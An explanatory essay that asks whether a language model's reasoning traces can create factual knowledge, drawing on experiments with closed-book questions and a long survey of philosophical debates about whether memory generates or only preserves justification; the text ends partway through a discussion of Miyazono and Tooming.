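# Can a language model's reasoning create factual knowledge, or only pass on what it has stored?

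## The question and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing, and has then been trained further to hold conversations and answer questions. The leading models now write out some reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, helps most obviously with mathematics and programming, but it also makes models more accurate on questions of fact, even closed-book questions, which a model must answer without search, documents or other tools. This is puzzling because the model receives no new evidence while it writes. The reasoning may retrieve something the model stored in training, work out something it had not stored, or produce a guess that looks better supported than it is. Telling these apart takes experiments and also some philosophy, since people were arguing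 about whether memory and inference can create knowledge long before language models existed.

The answer may differ from case to case, as two questions put to the same model show. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model with reasoning that a user can switch on or off, in what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on. Yet the trace, the text the model generated as its reasoning, contained nothing about the date. It contained a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that the model could not run. When the researchers replaced the trace with "Let me think." repeated to a similar length, the model again answered 2018.

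Suppose someone asks the model whether Pennington died before the birth of Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. She died in 1952 and he was born in 1955, so the answer is yes. Probably nobody had written that down, so the model is unlikely to have seen it in training. A trace is clearly useful here because the model can use it to write down the two years and compare them.

One wrong answer and one right answer about the Pennington date prove little, because a model picks its words partly at random. A model with only a rough idea of the date could answer either 2018 or 2019. On the second question, a model that knows neither year still has an even chance of being right.

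### How a model stores facts, and what a trace changes

As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a language model is a network of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. During training, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in many texts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the predictions. A network that often has to continue "The capital of Germany is" ends up with weights that favor "Berlin", though it contains no list of facts.

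*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that facts are stored in layers called multi-layer perceptrons. These layers take in a pattern representing the subject (the key) and output a pattern representing the associated fact (the value). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this arrangement to a switchboard wired by training. The key is often noisy because other layers have to assemble it from the wording of the question, so a model can fail to recall a fact that is in its weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, therefore distinguish storing a fact from being able to answer questions about it. They count a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one in which the model learned it.

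A model's weights stop changing after training, so a trace written at inference time, when the finished model answers questions, cannot add anything to the store. It can change the input, though. Each token the model writes joins the text from which it computes the next one, so a trace gives the network more rounds of computation before it answers, and may also add useful words to the input. Millière and Buckner note that some problems have steps that must be done in sequence, and that a model can solve these with a trace but not in a single pass through its layers.

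A trace might recall an answer or derive it. Recall is producing a stored fact in answer to a question. Derivation is using other things the model has to infer an answer that was not itself stored. The question about the Pennington date is a single-hop question because one fact answers it. The comparison with Berners-Lee is a multi-hop question because it requires combining two facts.

A model that answers a multi-hop question at once may have derived the answer without writing out the steps, or it may have memorized the answer or used a shortcut. The number of hops does not show which. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* gives the example of the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-hop questions right and 34% of three-hop ones, while Anthropic's Claude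 Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Smaller models mostly cannot do this. In one test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model scored at least 99% when a question about a birth year took one step. When the answer depended on a second person, most stayed near random guessing, and only the largest, with eight billion weights, reached about 50%. Large models can therefore combine facts without writing out the steps some of the time.

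### Belief, justification and knowledge

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge and of what makes beliefs reasonable. To believe something is to take it to be true. Suppose Anna believes that the last bus leaves at 11:40. Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable, rather than just true, and Anna's belief is justified because she read the timetable this morning. On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. If Anna had only guessed the time correctly, her belief would be true but unjustified, so she would not know when the bus leaves.

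Most philosophers now think that the traditional account leaves something out, because a belief can meet its conditions and still be true by luck. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) retell a standard case in *Defining Knowledge*. A man looks into a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is standing out of his sight. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he does not seem to know that there is a sheep in the field.

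Having good grounds is also different from believing on those grounds. Suppose Anna has read the timetable but believes the answer is 11:40 only because those are her lucky numbers. Philosophers would say that she has propositional justification (the grounds are available to her and support the claim) but lacks doxastic justification (her belief does not rest on them). This distinction matters for reasoning traces because a trace may lay out good grounds for an answer that the model reached in some other way.

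A belief can also lose its support. If Anna finds a notice at the stop announcing a new winter timetable, what she read this morning no longer makes her belief reasonable, even if the last bus still leaves at 11:40. The notice is a defeater, a reason that cancels the support a belief would otherwise have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* uses the term prima facie justification for support that is good enough unless a defeater turns up.

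Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalists hold that justification depends only on a person's own mental life, so two people with exactly the same mental life have exactly the same justification. Externalists deny this. The most relevant externalist theory here is process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, two travelers in different towns might each glance at a station clock and correctly conclude that it is noon. Their experiences match in every detail, but one clock keeps good time, while the other is often hours off and happens to be right at this moment. An internalist would say the two travelers are equally justified, while a reliabilist would say that only the one who read the reliable clock is justified.

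### Three things "new" can mean

People who ask whether a model can create knowledge often have different kinds of novelty in mind.

An answer may be new only in the sense that the model gives it after a reasoning trace but would not have given it immediately. If the weights already stored the year of Pennington's induction, then 2018 was new only in this sense.

A claim may be new to the model, meaning that the weights did not store it and the model reached it at inference time. The comparison with Berners-Lee would normally count, although philosophers dispute whether a conclusion adds anything to premises that already entail it. In practice, it is hard to show that a claim was not stored. Calderon and colleagues found some facts that models failed to reproduce in their original context but got right with reasoning. They caution that these may be derivations, educated guesses, or stored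 facts that their test missed.

Finally, a claim may be new to everyone, and this can be the easiest kind to produce. The blogger Andy Masley asked Anthropic's model Claude how many pieces of avocado toast, at Washington restaurant prices, would equal the cost of renovating the city's Union Station. Claude answered roughly half a billion. It supplied sources, so this was not a closed-book question. Masley could check the reasons for each premise, and so gained a justified true belief that probably nobody had held before. Masley admits that by this standard a couple of web searches can create knowledge too. Masley suspects that people who deny that AI can create knowledge really mean new concepts, such as negative numbers before anyone had thought of them, and is much less confident that models can produce those.

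The comparison of Pennington with Berners-Lee is trivial, though it may well be new to everyone. The date of her induction is on public record, yet it was apparently harder for the model to produce. Whether a statement is new to the world is therefore a poor guide to what the reasoning did. For closed-book answers, we need to distinguish information that is new to this answer from information that is new to the model.

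### Whether a model can know anything

One objection to this question is that knowledge requires belief, and belief requires a mind. If a language model has no beliefs, it has nothing to justify, so it makes no sense to ask whether its reasoning creates knowledge.

In 2024, Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, including roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 33% of the philosophers said no and 24% said yes, while 21% of the computer scientists said no and 55% said yes. These answers reflect opinion about the models of that time.

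The paper's more lasting contribution is to show that the verdict depends on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues set out five definitions: true belief that is consistent with everything else one believes; justified true belief; a basic state that nothing simpler explains; belief that comes from intellectual virtue, meaning from aiming at the truth; and belief that leads to correct predictions. Of those surveyed, 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed with the virtue definition. The researchers then tried some of the definitions on a small model, Llama-3-8B. It failed the first because it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. But when asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the features of mammals and noted that platypuses are an exception to some of them. The researchers counted this as knowledge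 under the second definition, provided that someone has verified the steps. That verdict seems too generous. An explanation written on request may show that good grounds for the answer exist (propositional justification) without showing that the model's original answer rested on them (doxastic justification).

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) restate the skeptical case in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, denying that language models are epistemic agents. They describe text generation as a random walk in which the model draws each token from probabilities it learned from human writing. The model produces true and false continuations by the same procedure, which makes no reference to truth. On this account, a larger model has better probabilities but follows the same procedure, and a reasoning trace would just add more steps. They coin the word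 "Epistemia" for what happens to users, who get the feeling of knowing without the work of judging.

The warning about users is a good one, and even *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), which attacks the paper's stage-by-stage comparison of human and machine judgment, accepts it. The argument about models is weaker. It infers that models only predict tokens from the fact that developers train them to do so, a kind of inference Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This overlooks the later rounds of training, which reward other things, and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of it. A probability distribution can favor true sentences heavily or hardly at all, so we need to measure how strongly a model's distribution favors them.

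Belief may also be measurable. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) rejects as misguided several arguments that models cannot have beliefs, and treats the question as empirical. The evidence so far is mixed. Researchers have used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. Millière and Buckner report that probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used to train them. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) had more success in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Altering the internal activity that their probes picked out reliably changed what the models did, although these internal states were only moderately coherent. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, including a minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays rather than by what it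 is made of.

Others have looked for a kind of knowledge that a machine could have. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when a single internal state is the common cause of all the behavior that fits the rule. This definition concerns the system's internal structure and doesn't require awareness. None of these proposals has won general agreement, and even if one did, a demanding view of reasoning would still imply that models don't reason. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, for example, holds that a thinker draws an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion, which a system without beliefs cannot do.

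We can ask the question about reasoning as a question about a process, without first settling whether models have beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that they do, but still assesses their outputs as claims to knowledge. A model that announces a Tuesday delivery without access to tracking data has made an unjustified assertion, whatever is going on inside it. We can similarly borrow the reliabilist's test and compare how often a model's answers are true when it reaches them through a reasoning trace and when it answers at once. The result will depend on which answers we group together, since a process that does well on capital cities may do badly on the dates of minor awards.

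One can also ask what a human reader comes to know. Someone who reads the trace about Pennington's induction gets a year but no evidence for it in the trace, and can rely only on the model's track record, as one might trust a friend who is good with dates. Someone who reads a trace about Pennington and Berners-Lee gets two years to look up and a comparison the reader can check. If both years are right, that reader can learn whether one person died before the other was born, even if the model never knew it. But the comparison will look just as good if the model made up one of the years.

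## Whether memory can justify a belief or only keep it justified

People often rely on memory without recalling the evidence for what they remember. Someone who learned at school that Lincoln was assassinated in Ford's Theater has usually forgotten which teacher or textbook the fact came from. The belief still seems reasonable, and most people would call it knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what memory contributes to its justification. Generativists hold that memory can itself justify a belief, as eyesight can, while preservationists hold that memory can only keep a belief justified after something else has justified it.

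### Two theses called preservationism

Lackey (2005), in *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, argues against preservationism, which was then the standard view. As Lackey formulates it, preservationism holds that a person knows something from memory only if (i) she knew it earlier and (ii) she originally acquired that knowledge from a source other than memory, such as her senses or another person's word. The view sets parallel conditions for justified belief, which imply that memory cannot turn an unjustified belief into a justified one.

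Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, defends the view that memory can only keep a belief justified. In his example, he sees a water bottle on his desk in good light, and perception gives him both the belief that it is there and the justification for believing it. When he recalls the bottle later, memory preserves both. On this view, a belief can become better justified through new evidence, but not merely by being stored in memory.

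Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, uses "preservationism" for a different thesis, that if a person formed a justified belief and has kept it in memory, the belief is still prima facie justified. A better name for this would be the persistence thesis. It attributes an ability to memory, whereas the two clauses limit what memory can do, so a philosopher can accept persistence and reject the limit. For example, Bernecker (2010), in *Précis of memory*, argues that memory can generate justification, yet Frise counts him among the supporters of persistence. Frise complains that writers who said they were attacking preservationism kept attacking the limit, and that persistence went unchallenged for over forty years.

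### Why preservationism seems right

If memory is a store, a remembered belief should be no better justified than it was when it was stored. Michael Dummett, whom Tooming and Miyazono cite as an example of the traditional view, held that memory maintains knowledge and is not a source of it. Tyler Burge compared memory to testimony. *Is Memory Preservation?* describes his comparison this way: memory carries a claim from the occasion when someone verified it to the occasion when she remembers it, much as testimony carries a claim from one person to another. In *On testimony*, an interview with Marshall, Lackey explained that philosophers often picture testimony as a bucket brigade, in which everyone needs a bucket of water in order to pass one on and somebody must have drawn the water from elsewhere. On the preservationist view, a person who remembers something is likewise passing on to her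 later self a claim she already had.

The same view applies to irrational beliefs. David Owens held that a belief adopted irrationally does not become more rational by staying in memory for years. Alexander Jackson sums this up as "garbage in, garbage out," a slogan the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

Alvin Goldman compares a belief from a good source with the same belief from a bad one. Sally reads in the science pages of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it, and her belief still seems justified. If she had instead read it in the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, and forgotten that, Goldman holds that her belief would be unjustified, however confident she was in her memory. His judgment of the first case follows from the persistence thesis, and his judgment of the second from preservationism.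 According to Frise, Goldman finds the persistence thesis more obvious than process reliabilism, the theory he is best known for, and uses the thesis to argue for it.

Another worry is that if remembering created justification, a person might make a rumor more credible just by recalling it often. Matthew McGrath answers a version of this worry by pointing out that a belief can have two sources of support without having more support than either would give it alone.

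These considerations make it hard to believe that memory can justify a belief that began as wishful thinking. They apply less directly to a belief that came from a good source but had something else wrong with it, as in two of Lackey's counterexamples.

### Arthur, Nora and the inattentive driver

In the first case, which Senor retells, Arthur's Aunt Lola tells him that the mayor has been taking bribes. This is true, and Lola is generally reliable, as is the mayor's secretary, who told her. But the local media are covering for the mayor and reporting everywhere that the accusations are false. Arthur and Lola don't follow the news, so neither hears this.

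Lackey holds that Arthur does not yet know that the mayor takes bribes. If he had taken the minimal interest in his town that he should have, he would have seen the reports and believed them. They give him a normative defeater, which is a claim that counts against his belief and that he ought to accept, even though he has never come across it. Later the cover-up is exposed and the mayor's guilt becomes common knowledge. Arthur misses this news too, but if he had been following events, he would now believe that the mayor was guilty, so nothing he ought to believe counts against Lola's story any more. Lackey concludes that Arthur now knows from memory something he did not know when he first believed it, without having gained any evidence in between.

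Nora's college friends convince her that atheists are unreliable sources. She knows that another friend, Calvin, is an atheist, but he is extremely reliable. Calvin catches her off guard by telling her that Hitler had a Christian upbringing, and she believes him without thinking of her view about atheists. That view is a doxastic defeater, meaning one that the person actually believes, and Lackey holds that it prevents her from knowing what Calvin told her. Several years later, Nora has forgotten her distrust of atheists but still believes the claim about Hitler, solely because of what Calvin said. Lackey says that she now knows it, because her belief came from an excellent source and she no longer has a defeater for it. The example works only if Nora has not learned in the meantime that atheists are trustworthy, since a preservationist can agree that new evidence improves a belief.

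The remaining case, which Lackey described to Marshall, involves no defeater. A driver passes the I-55 freeway on his way to work and takes in more than he notices. The next day a friend asks whether construction has begun there. He thinks back to the drive, remembers seeing construction work, and correctly answers yes. Lackey argues that the driver neither believed nor knew this before the question, because he would not have made even a small effort to avoid the road. He now knows from memory that construction has begun.

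If any of these verdicts is right, clause (i) is false. Clause (ii) then fails too, because it describes where the earlier knowledge came from and there was no earlier knowledge. Lackey replaces the two clauses with four conditions for knowing something from memory. The person's cognitive system must have reliably registered the information earlier; it must have done so through a source other than memory; the person must reliably retrieve the information now; and she must have no undefeated defeater now.

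This proposal is more conservative than the title of Lackey's paper suggests. It still requires the information to come from a source other than memory, and excludes wishful thinking, which does not register anything reliably. The main changes are that the earlier state no longer has to be a belief, and that only present defeaters count.

### Whether a forgotten defeater still counts

Senor denies that Nora ever comes to know. Lackey had anticipated that a preservationist might say Nora's old distrust still counts against her belief. She argued that it cannot, because Nora no longer holds that distrust and, since it was an unjustified prejudice, she has no obligation to hold it. Senor replies that Lackey assumes only a defeater that still exists can cancel a belief's support, and that preservationists have no reason to agree. On their view, a belief that was unjustified when it entered memory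 stays unjustified until something new improves its standing.

He supports this by comparison with forgotten evidence. When Senor first learned about Ford's Theater, he could have named a reliable teacher or book. He no longer can, yet he is still justified, and a preservationist explains this by saying that the forgotten evidence still supports his belief. If forgotten evidence can still support a belief, a forgotten defeater should still be able to undermine one.

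Senor compares Arthur to a man who has exactly $25,000 and wants a car at that price, but sales tax adds another $2,500. The contract lets him pay the tax to the local assessor within a week, so he buys the car and never pays the tax. Two months later the government repeals it. He could now buy the same car legitimately with the same money, but this does not excuse his earlier purchase. In Senor's view, the end of the cover-up similarly does not improve the standing of a belief Arthur formed during it.

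This is less convincing than the argument about Nora. The buyer knowingly ran up a debt, which can remain after the law that created it is gone, but it is not obvious that Arthur owes anything comparable. Suppose a neighbor who also ignores the news hears the story from Lola for the first time today. The analogy implies that the neighbor knows the mayor took bribes and Arthur does not, even though both believe it because Lola told them.

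But preservationists do not need the analogy, because in Arthur's case the newspapers remove the defeater, and memory only keeps his belief in place while the news changes. If Arthur ends up with knowledge, clause (i) is false as Lackey wrote it, but memory is not responsible for the improvement. Nora's case is the better test because her own forgetting removes the defeater.

### Whether lifting a defeater creates support

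In the other reply, Senor accepts Lackey's verdicts but denies that they matter. This reply depends on the difference between prima facie justification, which a defeater can still cancel, and ultima facie justification, which a belief has once everything relevant is considered.

Suppose a museum visitor sees a piece of parchment that looks red and believes that it is red. She then reads a notice saying that this one exhibit is lit by red light. The notice is left over from yesterday's display and the light is actually white, but she has no way of knowing that. Her eyes gave her prima facie justification, which is sufficient if nothing defeats it, but the notice stops it from becoming ultima facie justification. Nobody concludes from this that perception fails to generate justification, because perception can only supply the prima facie kind, and whether something defeats it depends on factors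 outside perception itself.

Senor applies the same standard to memory, which would be generative only if storing a belief could by itself give it prima facie justification that it lacked. Arthur and Nora each had a reliable informant, so their beliefs had prima facie justification from the start. Later, a defeater stopped blocking that justification. Senor concludes that cases of this form could never show that memory is generative, even if everything Lackey says about them is correct.

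Bernecker describes the process in nearly the same way but still calls it generation. On his moderate generativism, memory can produce a justified belief by removing a defeater, which lets support that was already there justify the belief, but it "cannot bring about new elements of justification." Memory cannot justify a belief that never had the potential to be justified. Bernecker's example is a belief that was true only by luck, so forgetting the dog would not help the man who mistook it for a sheep.

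Senor and Bernecker agree that no new support appears, so their disagreement over whether to call this "generation" is largely about a word. Senor's standard seems better for deciding whether memory is a source in the way that perception is, because it would be odd to say that forgetting a misleading notice is a way of finding out the color of a parchment. But his standard does not settle the substantive disagreement over whether Nora's belief is justified in the end.

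The cases also depend on Lackey's account of defeaters. Graham and Lyons argue in *The Structure of Defeat* that doxastic and normative defeaters, as Lackey understands them, do not exist. If an unjustified prejudice cannot defeat a well-founded belief, Nora may have known about Hitler's upbringing from the start. Arthur may likewise have known about the mayor from the start if reports he never saw cannot defeat his belief. If both did, neither goes from not knowing to knowing, and the two cases no longer threaten clause (i).

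### The detail that nobody noticed

The driver example is harder for preservationists to dismiss because the driver had no belief on the matter until his friend asked. Senor concedes that memory is generative here in "an obvious sense". He sets such examples aside because memory is producing a new belief, whereas he disputes the claim that memory can improve the epistemic standing of an existing belief.

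Bernecker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his reply, distinguishes propositional from doxastic justification. The driver had propositional justification from the moment he saw the construction, because perception gave him grounds for the belief. He first gains doxastic justification when he recalls the scene and forms the belief on those grounds. Memory therefore produces a justified belief but doesn't supply the grounds that justify it. Michaelian (2011) makes a related point in *Generative memory*, which is that the driver's belief is new but its content was already in his memory. Memory that produces new content would raise a different question.

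Some generativists also find this kind of example unpersuasive. *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (2019) supports generativism but lists Lackey's case of the unattended fact among the unconvincing defenses of it.

Bernecker's reply succeeds against the claim that memory gave the driver new grounds. But it does not save clause (i), which requires the person to have *known* or justifiably *believed* the fact earlier, and the driver did neither. The natural repair is to state the limit on memory in terms of grounds. Frise's formulation is roughly that all the justification a person has from memory for a belief ultimately came from other sources earlier. The driver is not a counterexample to that if seeing the construction gave him a reason to believe in it. Nora isn't either, since all her support came from Calvin.

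So Lackey is right that remembering can give people knowledge they did not have before. This is a real gain, because someone who has seen roadworks but has no belief about them will drive straight into the traffic. Preservationists can still say that the support for the new knowledge came from elsewhere. *Preservation and generation* (Senor 2017) states their position more cautiously, saying that a memory belief's justification depends, "generally speaking," on its standing when the person formed it, and that memory is not *typically* generative.

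### Lackey's rejoinder

Lackey (2007) answered Senor in *Why memory really is a generative epistemic source*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one part of her answer is that forgetting evidence and forgetting a defeater can affect justification differently. If so, we can infer little about Nora from the fact that Senor is still justified in his belief about Ford's Theater. Another part is that a person who knows she generally forms beliefs carefully has some support for a memory whose origin she can't recall, even if she has forgotten a defeater.

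The point about careful believers helps explain why forgetting evidence and forgetting a defeater might have different effects. Imagine two people who each have a belief they can't trace and a well-earned confidence in their own carefulness. One has forgotten good evidence, but her confidence makes up for the loss, so forgetting does her little harm. The other has forgotten a defeater, and since her confidence supports her belief just as well, she is better off than before. The effects differ because the two started from different positions, so forgotten things need not go on having effects.

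This weakens Senor's parity argument, which persuades only those who already explain the Ford's Theater belief by its past. But if Nora's belief is justified because she knows that she is careful, then its justification comes from her knowledge of her own record, which a preservationist can count as a separate source of support. She would also have this support for a belief she had picked up from a tabloid, if she had forgotten the source. Goldman considered a version of Sally's case in which she believes that she learned most of what she remembers in a proper way, and he still judged her *Enquirer* belief unjustified.

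Others have defended the forgetter on different grounds. Richard Feldman and McGrath point out that a person in Nora's position may have lost her only reason to doubt. She then has some reason to keep believing and none to stop, so it would be strange to tell her to drop the belief. Sinan Dogramaci starts from the purpose of calling beliefs unjustified, which he takes to be encouraging people to be trustworthy informants. Criticizing someone for a mistake she has entirely forgotten normally won't do this, so he thinks it is wrong to call her belief unjustified. Dogramaci's argument seems weaker, since a belief can have a bad basis even if pointing this out would do no good.

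### Whether the past matters in itself

Much of this dispute is about whether the past can bear directly on whether a person is justified now. On a time-slice theory, the past matters only through its present effects, such as the evidence she still has. On a historical theory, past facts can matter in themselves, even if no trace of them remains in her mind. This division is separate from the one between internalists and externalists. Historical views are more common among externalists, but an internalist can also hold that a person's past mental life matters directly.

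A time-slice theorist cannot appeal to evidence the believer has lost to explain why the belief about Ford's Theater is justified. Teroni, in *The Epistemological Disunity of Memory*, lists the substitutes: the impression of remembering, an inference, or the person's beliefs about where her judgment came from. The most popular is the impression of remembering, which John Pollock held gives a person prima facie justification for believing what she seems to recall. If he was right, memory passes even Senor's strict test, because the impression is new support rather than old support retrieved. Nora seems to remember that Hitler had a Christian upbringing and has no present reason for doubt, so she is justified. The problem is that the Sally who read the *Enquirer* is then justified too. Teroni objects that such an impression explains why a person is inclined to make a judgment but not why the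 judgment is justified.

Goldman's reliabilism, a historical theory, leads to the opposite verdict on Nora. On this theory, a reliable memory process yields justified beliefs if the beliefs that go into it are justified. Nora's belief was not justified when it went in, because of the defeater, so the theory gives no reason to call it justified later. Epistemic conservatives such as McGrath also hold a historical theory, but they can count her belief as justified. They hold that having believed something is itself a prima facie reason to go on believing it, and Nora has forgotten every reason against her belief.

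The choice of theory affects the other cases as well. Arthur's mind contains nothing about the cover-up either before or after it comes to light, so an internalist who looks only at the present should say that his justification never changed. In the driver's case, the choice affects what role memory plays in justifying his belief. Bernecker's reply traces the driver's grounds to what he saw the day before, which is natural if the past matters directly. A time-slice theorist will look at the memory the driver has in mind when he answers his friend.

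Both approaches have awkward results. Frise raises three problems for the persistence thesis, and so for the historical theories that imply it. In one example, Smith formed a justified belief weeks ago and has since forgotten all his evidence. An exact mental duplicate of Smith then comes into existence, with the same beliefs and apparent memories. If only Smith's belief is justified, two identical minds differ in what they are justified in believing, which many philosophers find hard to accept. If both beliefs are justified, persistence cannot explain why the duplicate's is, since he has no past, and whatever does explain it may also explain why Smith's is.

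Another of Frise's problems concerns Brown, who learned something from a textbook called *United States History* and has forgotten where she learned it. She now discovers that the book is mostly false. If her belief stays justified, it is still supported by a source she has good reason to distrust. If it loses its justification, that is because she learned something that, as far as she can tell, has nothing to do with the belief. That loss of justification is less strange than Frise suggests for anyone who agrees with Senor that a belief's forgotten origins still matter.

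Frise's remaining problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, concerns a person who still holds a justified belief but cannot recall the answer when she wonders about the matter. If this failure weakens her justification, persistence does not easily explain why, and rival theories offer simpler explanations. If the failure does not weaken it, her belief is as justified as it would be if she had recalled the answer clearly. But a dim recollection would presumably have left her with less justification than a clear one, and therefore with less than she has after failing to recall the answer at all.

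Time-slice theories have a harder time with the two Sallys. If both have the same impressions and the same confidence in their memories, a time-slice internalist has to treat their beliefs as equally justified, although one came from a serious newspaper and the other from a tabloid. One can soften this conclusion by distinguishing what a person has reason to believe from how well founded her belief is. The Sally who read the *Enquirer* may have no better option now than to trust her memory, so she can reasonably keep believing that broccoli is healthy. But her belief still came from a tabloid, which matters to anyone deciding whether to take her word for it.

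Nora's case is harder to decide, because her belief came from a source that was reliable all along. But by her own standards at the time, she should not have believed Calvin. That fault matters when judging whether she formed her belief responsibly, but not when judging whether her information is reliable.

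## Whether new content from memory brings new justification

The dispute over Lackey's cases was about when a belief in something already stored became justified. But people also remember things they never perceived and were never told. Michaelian argues that beliefs about these additions can be justified too. If so, memory generates justification in a stronger sense than Lackey claimed, because it supplies both the belief and its content.

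### How people remember what they did not see

The best-known example is boundary extension. When subjects study a photograph and later draw it from memory, many draw more of the scene than the photograph showed. When they see the same photograph again, they tend to judge it to be more of a close-up than before. A common explanation is that people automatically fill in what probably lay beyond the edge, using general expectations about the layout of such scenes. Michaelian stresses that the extra content enters the memory as it forms, and that the subject does not infer it after looking at the scene.

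However, Hall and Geng's *Object-based attention during scene perception elicits boundary contraction in memory* (2024) describes a later study in which Bainbridge and Baker tested more than 1,000 images on 2,000 people. They found that people tend to remember close-ups of a central object as wider than they were, and distant views with scattered objects as narrower. One interpretation, described in *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment*, is that memory shifts a scene toward a typical viewing distance.

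Whether people remember more or less of a scene than they saw also depends on attention. Hall and Geng showed 15 scenes to 72 students. Half searched each scene for a particular object, and half only memorized the scene. Of the searchers' drawings, 62% showed too little of the scene and 31% showed too much. The memorizers' drawings split about evenly. In *The Accuracy and Precision of Memory for Natural Scenes*, 107 people tried to pick out views they had seen from among slightly nearer and farther versions, and showed no overall bias in either direction. Michaelian wrote in 2011 that boundary extension, or remembering more of a scene than one saw, was the rule and not the exception. That now looks too strong, although boundary extension does sometimes occur.

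Memory conjunction errors combine parts of different experiences. *On the Putative Epistemic Generativity of Memory and Imagination* (Miyazono and Tooming, 2023) describes an experiment in which people who had read the words "blackmail" and "jailbird" sometimes remembered reading "blackbird." In another study, participants kept diaries. One had written about going to a dance with Richard and to a masquerade with Tom. The experimenters later listed possible features of the dance, including Tom's presence, and asked which were correct. Participants sometimes accepted such false details and often constructed a story of the event that included them.

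Event completion adds a missing moment to an event. In 2011, Strickland and Keil showed people videos of a man kicking a ball, some of which left out the moment of contact. Some of these incomplete videos then showed the ball in flight, some cut to something irrelevant such as a person walking, and some were scrambled. The experimenters then showed a picture of the contact and asked whether it had been in the video. People who had seen the ball fly off wrongly said yes 74% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another, compared with 51% and 28% for the irrelevant ending and 47% and 27% for the scrambled video. People therefore reported the missing contact much more often when the rest of the video implied it, although in the first experiment they were wrong about half the time even when it didn't.

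Kominsky and colleagues (2021) investigated why people falsely remember seeing a missing moment of an event. Whether the event was familiar made little difference, as did whether the object turned into a different kind of thing partway through. But people filled in the missing moment 78% of the time when the object's path was continuous and 68% when it was not. Papenmeier and colleagues (2019) had found that people made this kind of mistake even after learning that the experiment was about false memories.

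### Michaelian's argument

Michaelian's argument has three premises:

1. Memory produces content that was not in the original experience.
2. The process that produces this content is reliable.
3. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

So people can be justified in believing the new content. Michaelian concludes that memory generated this justification, since memory produced the content and the justification did not come from an earlier belief.

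The experiments support the first premise. Psychologists call memory constructive because people keep only part of what they perceive, reduce it to its gist and combine it with what they already know. When people recall an event, they use what is left and their general knowledge to form a kind of hypothesis about what happened.

The second premise may seem odd, since these experiments mostly record mistakes. Michaelian replies that psychologists study mistakes because they reveal processes that normally go unnoticed. His main example of a helpful process is source monitoring, by which people judge where a memory came from. Memories of real events usually contain more sights and sounds than memories of daydreams, so a detailed memory is probably of something that happened. Some daydreams are detailed too, so this cue can mislead, but it is generally reliable. Michaelian also limits how much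 memory can add. If a person's recollection goes too far beyond what she stored, she only seems to remember, though he admits that this limit is vague.

This makes it plausible that memory as a whole is reliable, but it does not show that the additions are. Most of what a woman remembers about a street may be true because she saw it, while the parts that her memory filled in are often false. As with a model's answers, whether we call the process reliable depends on which cases we group together. In this case, we could consider all remembering or only the filling in of gaps. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Wang and Michaelian (2026), in *The Generationist Turn in the Epistemology of Memory*, argue that we should not assess memories influenced by imagination separately, because imagination operates within the ordinary process of remembering. But if the woman wants to know whether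 there was a fifth tree beyond the edge of her view, she needs to know how often memory is right about such things, and its accuracy about what she did see is not much help.

The third premise is reliabilism, which many philosophers reject. Teng argues in *The justificatory power of memory experience* that reliabilism faces skeptical challenges here, and that constructed memories are also a problem for dogmatism, a view like Pollock's about the impression of remembering. Frise is more pessimistic, arguing that even our accurate beliefs about remembered events are usually not knowledge.

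### New content without new support

Miyazono and Tooming accept that memory produces new content, but deny that new justification follows. They call a process psychologically generative if it produces new representations and epistemically generative if it produces new justification. Wild guessing, for example, is psychologically generative but not epistemically generative, because it produces new representations with nothing to support them.

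They also set a higher standard for generating justification than Lackey did. In their view, gaining a justified belief is not enough, since the driver did that by drawing on what he had seen. They have since stated their standard as two conditions. The person must now have justification from memory for the claim, and no other source may have given her prima facie propositional justification for it earlier, even if she never formed the belief.

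They argue that new content alone does not satisfy both conditions. Suppose Naomi once ate a chicken sandwich at Popeyes and, another time, a cheeseburger at McDonald's. Her memory combines the two, and she now remembers eating a McChicken at McDonald's. If this gives her no reason to believe that she did, memory has generated no justification. If she does have a reason, it is presumably that her eating habits make such a meal likely, and she could have inferred this before her memory mixed up the two meals.

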